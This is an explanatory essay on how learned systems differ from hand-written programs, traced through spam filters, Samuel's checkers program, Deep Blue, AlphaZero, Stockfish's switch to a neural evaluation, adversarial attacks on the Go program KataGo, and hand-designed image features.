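# Hand-written programs and learned systems: what it means for a machine to learn without being programmed

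## Two ways to give a machine a behaviour

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. When people want a machine to sort letters or play chess, they can work out the steps and write them down. In machine learning, they instead write a general procedure for adjusting numbers and run it on examples of the job, and the resulting numbers determine what the machine does. People program much of such a machine but don't write down its behaviour. The popular description of these machines as learning "without being explicitly programmed", a phrase usually traced to the early days of computer checkers, is therefore about half right.

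A *hand-written program* is a system whose behaviour follows from rules or equations that people wrote for the task. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour depends on numbers that a learning algorithm set from data. Junk-mail filtering is a good example for comparing them because the job is small, and people did it both ways within a few years and recorded how it went.

The distinction also has some legal weight, but the legal definition of AI does not match the category of learned systems. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a spam filter trained on sorted e-mail as an example of what the Act covers. But the guidelines also count old medical expert systems as AI, although human specialists supplied their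 rules, and they exclude certain optimisation systems that use logistic regression, the method of the learned filter below.

### The filter as a rule

Here is a complete hand-written filter: if the message contains the word "free" and the sender is not in the address book, put it in the junk folder.

Anyone who reads that line can work out what will happen to any message, and can change what happens by editing it. Most of its faults are also easy to see. For example, it sends a stranger's message saying "feel free to call me about the job" to the junk folder. Other faults are less obvious. If the code looks for the letters f-r-e-e rather than the whole word, it also matches "freeze" and "freelance", and its author may learn this only when a freelancer complains.

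Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described spending about six months writing rules of this sort for his own mail. A test for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his junk and wrongly caught 1.2% of his wanted mail. The last few percent of junk were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter he lost more innocent messages. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had also complained that users must keep retuning their rules as junk changes, and that a rule usually returns only yes or no, with no degree of confidence. Confidence matters because losing a wanted message is much worse than reading an advertisement.

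### The same filter, learned

A *feature* is a quantity computed from the input that the rest of the system uses. The learned filter uses the same two features as the hand-written rule. The first, x₁, is 1 if the message contains "free" and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the sender is known and 0 otherwise. The filter combines them with three adjustable numbers, its *parameters*: a weight w₁ on x₁, a weight w₂ on x₂, and a bias b that it adds for every message.

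z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second formula converts z, which can be any number, to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the message is junk. If p is above 0.5, the message goes to the junk folder. A feature with a positive weight counts as evidence that the message is junk, and one with a negative weight counts as evidence against it.

To find the weights, the filter needs *labelled data*, here messages that a person has marked as junk or wanted. It needs an *objective*, the score that people choose for the learning algorithm to raise or lower; the usual one here is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the filter assigns to the correct labels, and higher is better. And it needs a *learning algorithm*, a hand-written procedure that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. *Training* means running that procedure over the data.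 For this model the procedure is short. The slope of the score with respect to z is 1 − p for a junk message and −p for a wanted one, so after each message the algorithm adds to each weight

step size × (label − p) × input

where the label is 1 for junk and 0 for wanted, and the bias counts as having an input of 1. The size of the correction is therefore the size of the error, and a weight moves only if its feature was present.

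All three parameters start at 0, the step size is 1, and training uses two messages. The prize mail, "claim your free holiday", comes from a stranger, is junk, and has features (1, 0). The friend's mail, "are you free on Friday?", comes from a known sender, is wanted, and has features (1, 1).

| | Weight on "free" | Weight on known sender | Bias | Junk probability, prize mail | Junk probability, friend's mail |
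|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the prize mail | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| After the friend's mail | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| After three passes | 0.03 | −1.65 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| After ten passes | 0.65 | −3.38 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Training on the prize mail raises its junk probability from 0.50 to 0.73, as intended. But the friend's mail also contains "free", so its probability rises to 0.73 as well. Correcting that mistake lowers the two numbers that the messages share, so the prize mail's probability falls to 0.39 and it would now reach the inbox.

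Training on the same two messages again repairs the damage. The prize mail has a 0 for known sender, so training on it doesn't change that weight. Training on the friend's mail always lowers it. As the weight falls, so does the error on the friend's mail, and that mail then lowers the shared numbers by less. On the first pass they rose by 0.50 and fell by 0.73. On the third they rise by 0.56 and fall by 0.41, and from then on the filter sorts both messages correctly. This works only if some setting of the three numbers fits both labels. If the recipient marked the same message junk on Monday and wanted on Tuesday, no number of passes would make the filter match both labels. It also helps that this objective has no false local maxima, which are settings that every small change makes worse although a better setting exists elsewhere.

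The hand-written rule keeps a stranger's message that does not contain "free", but the learned filter, after ten passes, gives it z = 0.65, a junk probability of 0.66, and discards it. Both training messages contained "free", so the word did not distinguish them, and training attributed the whole difference to the sender. How a learner treats cases that its data never covered depends on its built-in assumptions, called its *inductive bias*. The model can express the original rule, since weights of 2 and −2 with a bias of −1 reproduce it on all four possible inputs, but two training messages were too few to determine it.

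Real filters worked much like this toy. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, used the same update, without the bias, on a model with one weight for every word in a message or its headers. All weights started at 0, and the step size was 0.02, so no single message could move a weight by more than that. They set the threshold so that the filter blocked one wanted message in a thousand. On a collection of Enron mail, which they had used to tune the filter, it then missed 1.72% of the junk, slightly better than the best competition entry. On a collection they had never seen, it missed 6.6%, while the best entry missed 3.56%. The second comparison is fairer because they had not tuned the filter on that collection, and the result is still respectable for a dozen lines of code.

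Graham's program counted words in about 4,000 junk and 4,000 wanted messages to estimate how strongly each word indicated junk. By his own count, on his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 junk messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted ones. It also found clues he had missed in six months of writing rules, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which indicated junk as strongly as any pornographic term.

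People still made many of the decisions in these filters. Graham doubled the word counts from wanted mail to protect it, and chose by trial and error the probability of 0.4 that his filter gives to a word it hasn't seen before. Sahami and colleagues added about 35 phrases ("FREE!", "only $") and about 20 other features, most of which came out of a short brainstorming meeting. With words alone, their filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it stopped was junk. With the extra features, the figures were 98.3% and 100%, on a fairly small test set of 251 messages. They also decided that a message should count as junk only above a probability of 99.9%. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, list the components of any such classifier as the features, the function that turns them into a probability, the objective and the algorithm that optimises it.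 People supplied all four for these filters, and the weights came from the data.

### Features, layers and unlabelled data

A single weighted sum cannot represent every rule, whatever its weights. Suppose a recipient wants messages from the shops in her address book only when they offer something free, and wants messages from strangers only when they don't. A message is then junk when it has exactly one of two features, a sender in her address book or a free offer. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

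No choice of w₁, w₂ and b computes it. Suppose the filter junks a message when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0. Keeping (0, 0) requires b to be 0 or less. Junking (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, subtracting b cannot lower the total, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 too. But that is the sum for (1, 1), so the filter junks a message it was supposed to keep, and more data or more passes cannot fix this.

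Two intermediate features solve the problem. Let OR be 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and let AND be 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. The last step junks the message when OR − AND is above 0.5. Each of these three steps compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

| "Free" | Known sender | OR | AND | OR − AND | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | junk |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | junk |
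| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | keep |

OR and AND together form a *layer*, a stage of a neural network that computes its features from those of the previous stage. Without thresholds, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. In practice, networks replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve, such as the formula for p above, because a learning algorithm needs a slope to follow and a hard threshold doesn't provide one. Jurafsky and Martin therefore describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other.

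A person could have written OR and AND by hand here, or added one feature for "both present", and designers of older systems did a lot of this. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a full stop after "St.", which probably does not end the sentence if the word before has a capital letter, because "St." then stands for "Street". Designing such combinations takes a lot of work, which is why newer language systems learn their features. The learning algorithm sets the weights inside the layers along with the final ones, and it doesn't have to arrive at OR and AND. Adding together "free offer from a stranger" and "no offer from a known shop" works equally well. So anyone who wants to know which features a trained network uses has to examine the network.

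Labelling messages also takes work. Graham proposed a second delete button, delete-as-spam, so that users would produce labels while clearing their inboxes. A learning algorithm can also use *unlabelled data*, which here means messages that nobody has sorted. It can group similar messages, or it can hide part of each message and adjust the network to predict the hidden part from the rest, so that the targets come from the messages themselves. Learning without human labels is called *unsupervised*, and the hide-and-predict version is also called *self-supervised*. The European Commission's examples are predicting missing pixels in an image and predicting the next piece of a sentence. A network trained on a million unsorted messages might well contain features that respond to sales talk, and a few hundred labelled messages could then be enough to turn it into a junk filter.

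### What "predictable" and "under control" can mean

People who call a system unpredictable may be complaining about quite different things.

They may mean that it gives different outputs when someone repeats the same input. Neither junk filter does this once its numbers are fixed, though a filter that keeps learning after every message, like Goodman and Yih's, can treat the same message differently next week. Inconsistency between repeated runs is a current problem for agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Nine successes in ten score 0.64, and five in ten score 0. Ten failures in ten score 1, the maximum, because the score measures only consistency.

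Or they may mean that nobody can tell what the system will do with an input that nobody has tried. Anyone can predict what the hand-written rule will do by reading it, and what the three-number filter will do by checking its four possible inputs. But few people would have guessed from the two training messages that the filter would junk ordinary mail from strangers. If a filter has a weight for every word, a person can still compute the answer for any given message but can no longer see it by reading the weights.

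The remaining complaint is that nobody knows where the mistakes will occur. Graham, a programmer with a good friend called Morris, reported that his filter let through a junk message because it mentioned Perl, Python and somebody of that name. The filter was very accurate, but this failure was still hard to predict. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One fails on winding roads, so its passengers can decide when not to use it, while another fails in a pattern that has no simple description. They also point out that a classifier which is always wrong is perfectly predictable in this sense. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and they score it separately from consistency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*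 (2026) also distinguishes the two, for plain classifiers as well as agents. It seems best to use *consistency* for whether a system repeats its behaviour, and *predictability* for whether we can know what it will do on untried inputs and where it will fail.

Hand-written software can be unpredictable too. In the case of the freelancer's lost message, the code did exactly what its author wrote, but not what he meant. *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 advocacy essay *Keep the Future Human*, notes that nobody can predict a top chess program's moves, or they could beat it, yet the program will only play chess. Aguirre gives no evidence for his broader claim that conventional software rarely does anything its authors did not program, and whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what counts as "programmed". But as the chess example shows, we can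 predict the range of things a program will do without being able to predict its particular outputs.

Control also includes the ability to change one behaviour and leave the others alone. If a programmer adds "unless the message contains the word 'job'" to the hand-written rule, the treatment of a message can change only if it contains that word. This is less certain in a program of a million lines, since rules interact. In the learned filter, training on the friend's mail lowered the prize mail's score from 0.73 to 0.39, although nobody wanted to change how the filter treated prize mails. This happened because the two behaviours share parameters, and in a network with layers nearly every behaviour shares parameters with others.

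The other ability is to guarantee a limit, for example that no message from the address book ever lands in the junk folder. With the hand-written rule, this follows from the text of the rule. For the ten-pass filter, two calculations confirm it: a known sender's message gets 0.11 with "free" and 0.06 without. With thousands of words, nobody can try every combination, and a known sender's message might be junked because of the words in it. A simple fix, which Graham described as common practice, is to put a hand-written list of trusted senders in front of the filter and let their mail skip it. That limit holds whatever the weights are. It works because a line of code can check an address, but the same method can't guarantee "never discard anything I would have wanted to read", which no line of code can check.

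Zhou and colleagues define control as being able to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. Stopping a system and rejecting its decisions limit it from outside, but correcting its behaviour is difficult because different behaviours share the same parameters.

Four questions, then, apply to any system that does a job people could also have tried to program by hand:

1. What did people write? This includes the features, the objective and the learning algorithm, and also the choice of data.
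2. What did the learning algorithm set from the data: only the weights on features that people had chosen, or the features too?
3. What could anyone predict before the system was in use, about its outputs on untried inputs and about where it would fail?
4. What could people change afterwards without disturbing the rest, and what limits could they guarantee?

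## Checkers and chess: from chosen features to a learned evaluation

Programs that play board games have had the same two main parts since the 1950s. One is a *search*, which works through the possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those, and so on for several turns. The search can almost never reach the end of the game, so the other part, an *evaluation function*, scores each position where it stops. Over about sixty years, programmers went from writing the evaluation function by hand to training it, while they continued to write the search by hand. The shift is easy to trace because the function's job stayed nearly the same, and one chess program contained both a hand-written version and a learned one for three years.

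The search combines scores by assuming that a competent opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score for the program. Suppose the program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to scores of +100 or −20. After the second, they lead to +3 or +7. The first move is therefore worth −20 and the second +3, so the program should play the second. This procedure, called *minimax*, works backwards from the last positions to the first. It gives the current position a *search score*, which comes from looking ahead and can differ from the score that the evaluation function gives the same position directly.

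### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and, by 1955, a version that learned. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that following every line of play to the end would take 10²¹ centuries, even on a machine far faster than his. His program therefore looked at least three moves ahead, further when a capture was pending, and never more than twenty.

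The evaluation was a weighted sum, like the one in a simple junk-mail filter. Its main term was the lead in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel set this term himself and did not let the learning algorithm change it, because it defined the task. If its sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would make it better at that game instead.

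Samuel supplied 38 other candidate features, of which the program used 16 at a time. (He called them "parameters", a word that now usually means the adjustable numbers.) One feature counted the men on eight central squares, and another counted the men with only empty squares around them. Some resembled ideas that checkers experts used, and he found some more or less by accident. Experts also seemed to rely on ideas that he could not define well enough to program. He knew that a plain weighted sum cannot express how two features interact, so he included a few combinations, such as "A is present and B is not". Covering every pair of his 27 simple features in this way would have taken 1,404 combinations, far too many for his machine.

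He tried two methods of learning. The first, *rote learning*, stored positions from past games along with their search scores. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead and one of the positions where it stops is already stored. That position's score came from its own three-move search, so the program is in effect looking six moves ahead along that line. If it stores the new result too, it can look nine moves ahead in a later game.

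Early on, the program could fail to finish a game it was winning. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to another position stored as a win, so the program could move aimlessly among them. Samuel reduced each score slightly for every move it was passed back through, so quick wins scored higher than slow ones. He called this giving the program a sense of direction, and several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

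The store grew to about 53,000 positions. By then the program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that the middle game would need a store at least 20 times larger. One would expect a program that relies only on memory to have a weak middle game, because a stored position doesn't help with a slightly different one.

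The second method learned the weights. Nobody had labelled checkers positions as good or bad, the way people label messages for a junk filter, so Samuel got his targets from the search. A search score is usually more accurate than a direct evaluation of the position, even though both use the same evaluation function, because the search applies it after threats and captures have had time to play out. The program could therefore adjust the weights to bring its direct evaluation closer to the search score.

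At each turn, Samuel's checkers program saved the direct score of the current position and each feature's contribution to it. After both sides had moved, it searched ahead from the new position and subtracted the saved score from the new search score. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier position had been better than its score suggested, so the features that had counted in its favour should have more weight and those that had counted against it should have less. If delta was negative, the opposite applied.

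The program did not apply these corrections directly to the weights. For each feature it kept a running number C, which measured how reliably the feature had pointed the right way:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is 1 if the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta, and −1 if the signs were opposite. N starts at 16, so that one lucky move cannot make a new feature rank at the top, and rises with use to at most 256, so that old games gradually lose their influence. The first agreement moves C from 0 to about 0.06. The program then turned each C into a weight that was a power of two, which exaggerated the differences. After 42 games the highest C was 0.45, for a combination of mobility and control of the centre, and its weight had a size of 2¹⁸. A feature with a C of 0.19 had a weight of 2⁸, about a thousand times smaller.

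The program could also replace features. After each move, it marked the feature with the lowest C. When a feature had collected enough marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top. The learning algorithm thus selected features as well as weighting them, but only from Samuel's list.

When a program is trained to make one score match another, it can succeed by giving every position the same score, which makes the evaluation useless. Samuel remarked that his program might learn to count the squares on the board, a number that never changes. The term for the lead in pieces, whose weight was fixed, prevented this because it changes whenever one side wins a piece, whatever the other weights are.

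Samuel had two copies of the program play each other to produce enough games. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. In the first tests, Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. After three defeats, Alpha's changes were probably not improving its play, so the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero and let it continue from there. Samuel needed this crude step because the objective, unlike a simple junk filter's, had many false maxima.

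The first 28 games were uneven, with Alpha winning 16 and losing 12, and features kept trading places at the top of the list. One cause was that when the opponent blundered, the score rose and the learning algorithm credited whatever features had been favourable before the blunder. Samuel made the corrections smaller when delta was positive, introduced new features less often, and ran a second series, which Alpha won by 18 games to 4 with 6 draws. He warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating for some of the games. In the second series, the program took 13 or 14 games to detect that many of the features had started with the wrong sign.

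Samuel concluded in 1959 that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it, though he later described himself as not a very good player. The learned evaluation had different weaknesses from the rote learner. It played a good middle game but weak openings, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Nobody programmed either learner's pattern of strengths, but both make sense in hindsight. Memory helps most when the payoff comes much later or a position calls for a special technique. When positions vary widely and the consequences come soon, general weights are more useful.

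Samuel counted about 6,800 instructions in the program's routines, of which only 650 were for learning weights. The rest, all written by people, included the rules, the search and every feature.

### What the program could not do

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players, and the press treated the game as a landmark. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, taken from a book by the checkers programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, gives a much less flattering account. Nealey had not yet won his state championship. Schaeffer's program, Chinook, rated the game a draw until Nealey gave up the last guard on his back row at move 16. Samuel's program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 Samuel's program lost all eight games to the two contenders for the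 world title.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". He reported that it had lost four games by mail to the world champion, Walter Hellman, and drawn one hurried game with him.

Much of the second paper is about searching less. If one reply already makes a move worse than an alternative, the program can skip the other replies to that move. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes which move the search picks. Samuel calculated that, with about eight moves available in each position and the best ones examined first, looking ten moves ahead would take about five minutes instead of more than a thousand hours. Real savings were smaller, because the best moves aren't known in advance, but still enormous.

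Samuel also replaced the weighted sum with tables, in which the program used the features to look up a value. A table for five features that can each be −1, 0 or 1 has 3⁵ = 243 entries, one for each combination, so it can represent interactions that a sum misses. The values from the first tables were the inputs to a second set of tables, and those fed a final table that gave the score. This is fairly close to the layers of a neural network, with tables in place of weighted sums, although Samuel decided which features to group together.

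The program also learned from new data, about 250,000 positions from games between masters, and was trained to rate the master's move above the alternatives. Samuel measured success as (L − H) / (L + H), where L counts the moves that the program rated below the master's and H counts those it rated as high or higher. A perfect evaluation scores 1. With hardly any look-ahead, the weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept improving and reached 0.48 after about 175,000. The tables, a more flexible model, made better use of the same features but needed more data.

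The program was still limited by its features. Samuel wrote that getting it to generate its own features was as far off as it had been in 1959. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could rarely express what they knew in words, and "certainly not in words understandable to this programmer". This difficulty comes up wherever people try to write down a skill. An expert may judge a position well without being able to name the features the judgement depends on.

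### Who said "without being explicitly programmed"?

Textbooks commonly credit Samuel with defining machine learning in 1959 as the field that gives computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed. The biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* says this sentence is a paraphrase that does not appear verbatim in the 1959 paper. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Koza gives a different version, a question about how computers can learn to solve problems "without being explicitly programmed". He marks it "Attributed to Arthur Samuel (1959)". Later writers seem to have copied the attribution from each other.

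Samuel's own words are more modest. He complained that people had to specify methods of solving problems "in minute and exact detail", and hoped that learning would "eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort", though not all of it. In a 1962 essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), he described how weights could be tested and adjusted automatically, and concluded that "a machine so programmed" would learn from its experience. So for Samuel a learning machine was still programmed, and learning saved him only the work of finding the weights.

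### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Chess programmers built strong programs with features they chose themselves. The best known is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list among the reasons for its success a chess search engine on a single chip, many processors working in parallel, and a complex evaluation function. That function had about 8,000 features, most of them tuned by hand. One gave credit for a rook on the seventh rank, where it can attack the opponent's pawns from the side. An earlier version had about 6,400 features, and the team added more after studying its first match against Kasparov and its practice games with grandmasters. When a grandmaster showed that the machine misjudged some kind of position, the team could write a feature for it. This work took experts years, and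 the machine could only play chess.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero used no chosen features. Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave it the rules of the game, a hand-written search and a large neural network with random weights. The network takes a position and outputs a value v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and a probability p for each legal move. The search uses these probabilities to examine a small number of promising lines instead of nearly all of them.

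AlphaZero then played millions of games against itself. For every position, training adjusted the network to lower

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, so the first term trains the value to predict who wins. The π in the second term is the share of its effort that the search spent on each move, so the second term trains the network to guess at once which moves a long search would prefer. This second part is close to Samuel's idea, since a quick judgement again learns from a slow one. The first part removes his loophole without any hand-written lead in pieces, because the result of the game comes from the rules.

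DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours of training, and that the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. Those four hours involved far more computation than Samuel's eight or ten, because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. Chess programmers objected to the match conditions, such as the fixed minute per move and the version of Stockfish. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a longer match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

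The same learning algorithm, with a separately trained network for each game, also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Samuel had considered this route in 1959, calling it the "Neural-Net Approach". He expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines but put it aside because the networks that computers could then simulate were far too small. The method he used instead was practical at the time but required reprogramming for each new application.

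We can't tell from AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish how much of its advantage came from the learned evaluation. AlphaZero also searched differently, examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and ran on different hardware. To isolate the evaluation's effect, we would have to compare two versions of one program that differ only in their evaluation.

### One engine, two evaluations

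Stockfish, a free chess engine, provided that comparison in August 2020. Volunteers improve it by proposing changes and testing each one over thousands of games. Before that August, its evaluation computed a score from chess concepts that experts had written into the code. The volunteers tuned this "classical" evaluation on the results of their test games, so it did not rest on human opinion alone. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", using a technique from shogi engines. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

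Users could choose either evaluation, and both worked with the same alpha-beta search. The developers trained the network on scores for millions of positions, which they obtained by searching each position to a moderate depth. Those searches presumably used the classical evaluation at first, so the network would have learned from the code it was going to replace. It could still become more accurate than that code for the reason Samuel gave. Searching with a mediocre evaluation gives a better judgment of a position than the evaluation alone, and the network learned to reproduce the search's result without searching.

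The developers measured the improvement in *Elo*, the rating scale that chess federations use. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns a junk filter's sum into a probability, on a different scale. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 80 points gives 0.61, and one of 400 points gives 0.91. Running the formula backwards turns a match result into a rating difference. In the first row below, the network's score is (24,193 + 27,264/2) / 60,000, or 63.0%, which corresponds to a lead of 93 points.

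| Change tested | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network against classical, 1 processor thread (2020) | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | +92.8 |
| Network against classical, 8 threads (2020) | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | +89.5 |
| Classical code deleted (2023) | 100,000 | 24,916 | 49,492 | 25,592 | −2.35 |

The games in the first test were very fast, with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and the developers noted that the gain depended somewhat on the hardware. They cautiously announced it as more than 80 points, which is a lot for a mature program to gain from one component. The test isolated that component's effect about as well as such tests can, because both sides used the same search and had the same amount of time.

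The classical evaluation stayed in the program for another three years, but it was no longer developed. The developers had hoped it might supply extra inputs for the network or help guide the search, but neither idea worked. By 2023 the program used it only in positions where one side was so far ahead in material that a fast, rough answer was good enough. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* (2023) calls it probably the best of its kind, but it took up about a quarter of the code and someone had to maintain it. Deleting it weakened the program by about 2 Elo, as the last row of the table shows.

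Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the handcrafted evaluation, although some sources say it was version 16. Stockfish's developers wrote in their announcement of 16.1 that it "marks the removal" of that evaluation, and they had deleted the code from the development version in July 2023, after version 16 was released. Version 16.1 also introduced a second neural network for easily decided positions, which the old code had been handling.

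One hand-written piece of evaluation came back for a while. In September 2023 a developer added a plain count of material to speed up the search in some positions. A forum user announced that the classical evaluation had returned, and another replied that he had misunderstood the change. The reply seems right, because a count of material contains none of the old chess concepts. However, it is nearly the same as the one term that Samuel had refused to let his program learn.

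The search remained hand-written throughout. Stockfish is called a neural-network engine because it uses a trained network to score positions, but people still propose and test the code that decides which lines to examine, how deep to go and when to give up on a move.

### What the users lost

Some users were unhappy about the removal for reasons that had little to do with playing strength. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Soszynski (2023) asked what the old switch for the network now did, and learned that it no longer existed. A user called amchess, who maintains a variant named ShashChess, objected to the removal. He wrote that the classical evaluation had about a dozen factors that match the ideas in strategy books, and that a programmer could turn each of them on or off. He used this to build opponents that play like weaker humans, for example by ignoring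 one aspect of the game. He called the network a "blackbox", with thousands of factors and weights that nobody knows, and complained that Stockfish's own setting for weaker play just adds random errors.

Nobody in the thread disputed that the new evaluation was stronger. One participant picked a position and ran two copies of the engine on it, one with the classical code and one without. The copy with the classical code rated the position as lost after 38 seconds, while the other found a defence and rated it as equal after 3 seconds. One hand-picked position is very weak evidence, but the result was consistent with what the developers had already measured over far more games.

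When amchess (2023) returned to the subject at the end of July, a user called syzygy replied that the purpose of Stockfish development is to improve Stockfish. He said that weaker and more adjustable engines already existed, and that anyone could keep using an older version. He thought removing the old evaluation must have been somewhat bitter for those who had worked on it, but the project could hardly keep using testing time on code that did not make the engine stronger. The developers similarly reasoned that the code no longer mattered for strength and that there was little need to maintain it.

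I think each side is right about something different. If the goal is to win games, the network is better, and deleting a quarter of the program is worth losing 2 Elo. But amchess had identified a real loss of control. In the classical code, a programmer could find the lines about king safety, set their contribution to zero, and know which judgement had changed. The effect on the moves was harder to foresee, since a changed score can redirect the whole search. The network may well compute something about king safety, but no line of code contains it. Amchess mentioned Maia, a project that trains learned systems on human games so that they play like humans, but he added that this takes much more time than switching a factor off.

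### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go shows what can go wrong with a learned evaluation. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player removes an opposing group from the board by filling every empty point next to it. Hand-written evaluations never worked well for Go, because so much depends on whether large groups will be captured. KataGo, a free program trained by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human.

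Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a second program only to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker played against it repeatedly and was rewarded for winning. Their first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, and Go players reasonably objected that this hardly counted. A later one won by capturing stones, and it beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of their games.

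To win, the attacker places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won most of his games against a KataGo-based program.

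Looking ahead did not correct KataGo's misjudgement, because its search uses the same network to score positions. Unless the search reaches the actual capture, it collects many wrong scores that agree with each other. The problem also did not show in KataGo's results against ordinary opponents. Self-play had covered millions of games, but two copies of the program that share a misjudgement are unlikely to build such rings and exploit the error.

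If a hand-written evaluation scored rings wrongly, a programmer might look for the faulty rule and correct it. KataGo has no such rule to edit, so the natural repair is more training. Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first added hand-made examples of ring positions to KataGo's training. The second alternated for several rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced the network with one of a different design, in case the fault lay in how the usual design processes the board.

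Some of the defences stopped the known attackers, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against the defended program. These new attackers won roughly 80 to 90% of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on the ring, even though the researchers knew exactly which weakness they were trying to remove and were working with a game that has fixed rules and unlimited practice data.

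## Image features learned from unlabelled pictures

Useful features are even harder to write down for photographs than they were for Samuel's checkers program. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them, even though the scene is the same. A recognition program therefore needs features that stay about the same when the light or an object's position changes, but differ between kinds of object. Until about 2012, researchers mostly designed these features by hand. Most image-recognition systems now learn them from labelled pictures or, increasingly, from unlabelled ones.

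### Features designed by hand

One widely used design was SIFT, the Scale Invariant Feature Transform, which describes a picture by small patches around distinctive points. Lowe (2004) gave the whole procedure in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. The program blurs the picture by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. It looks for spots where the difference is larger, or smaller, than at all 26 neighbouring positions (eight at the same level of blur, and nine each at the levels above and below). A photograph of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 points.

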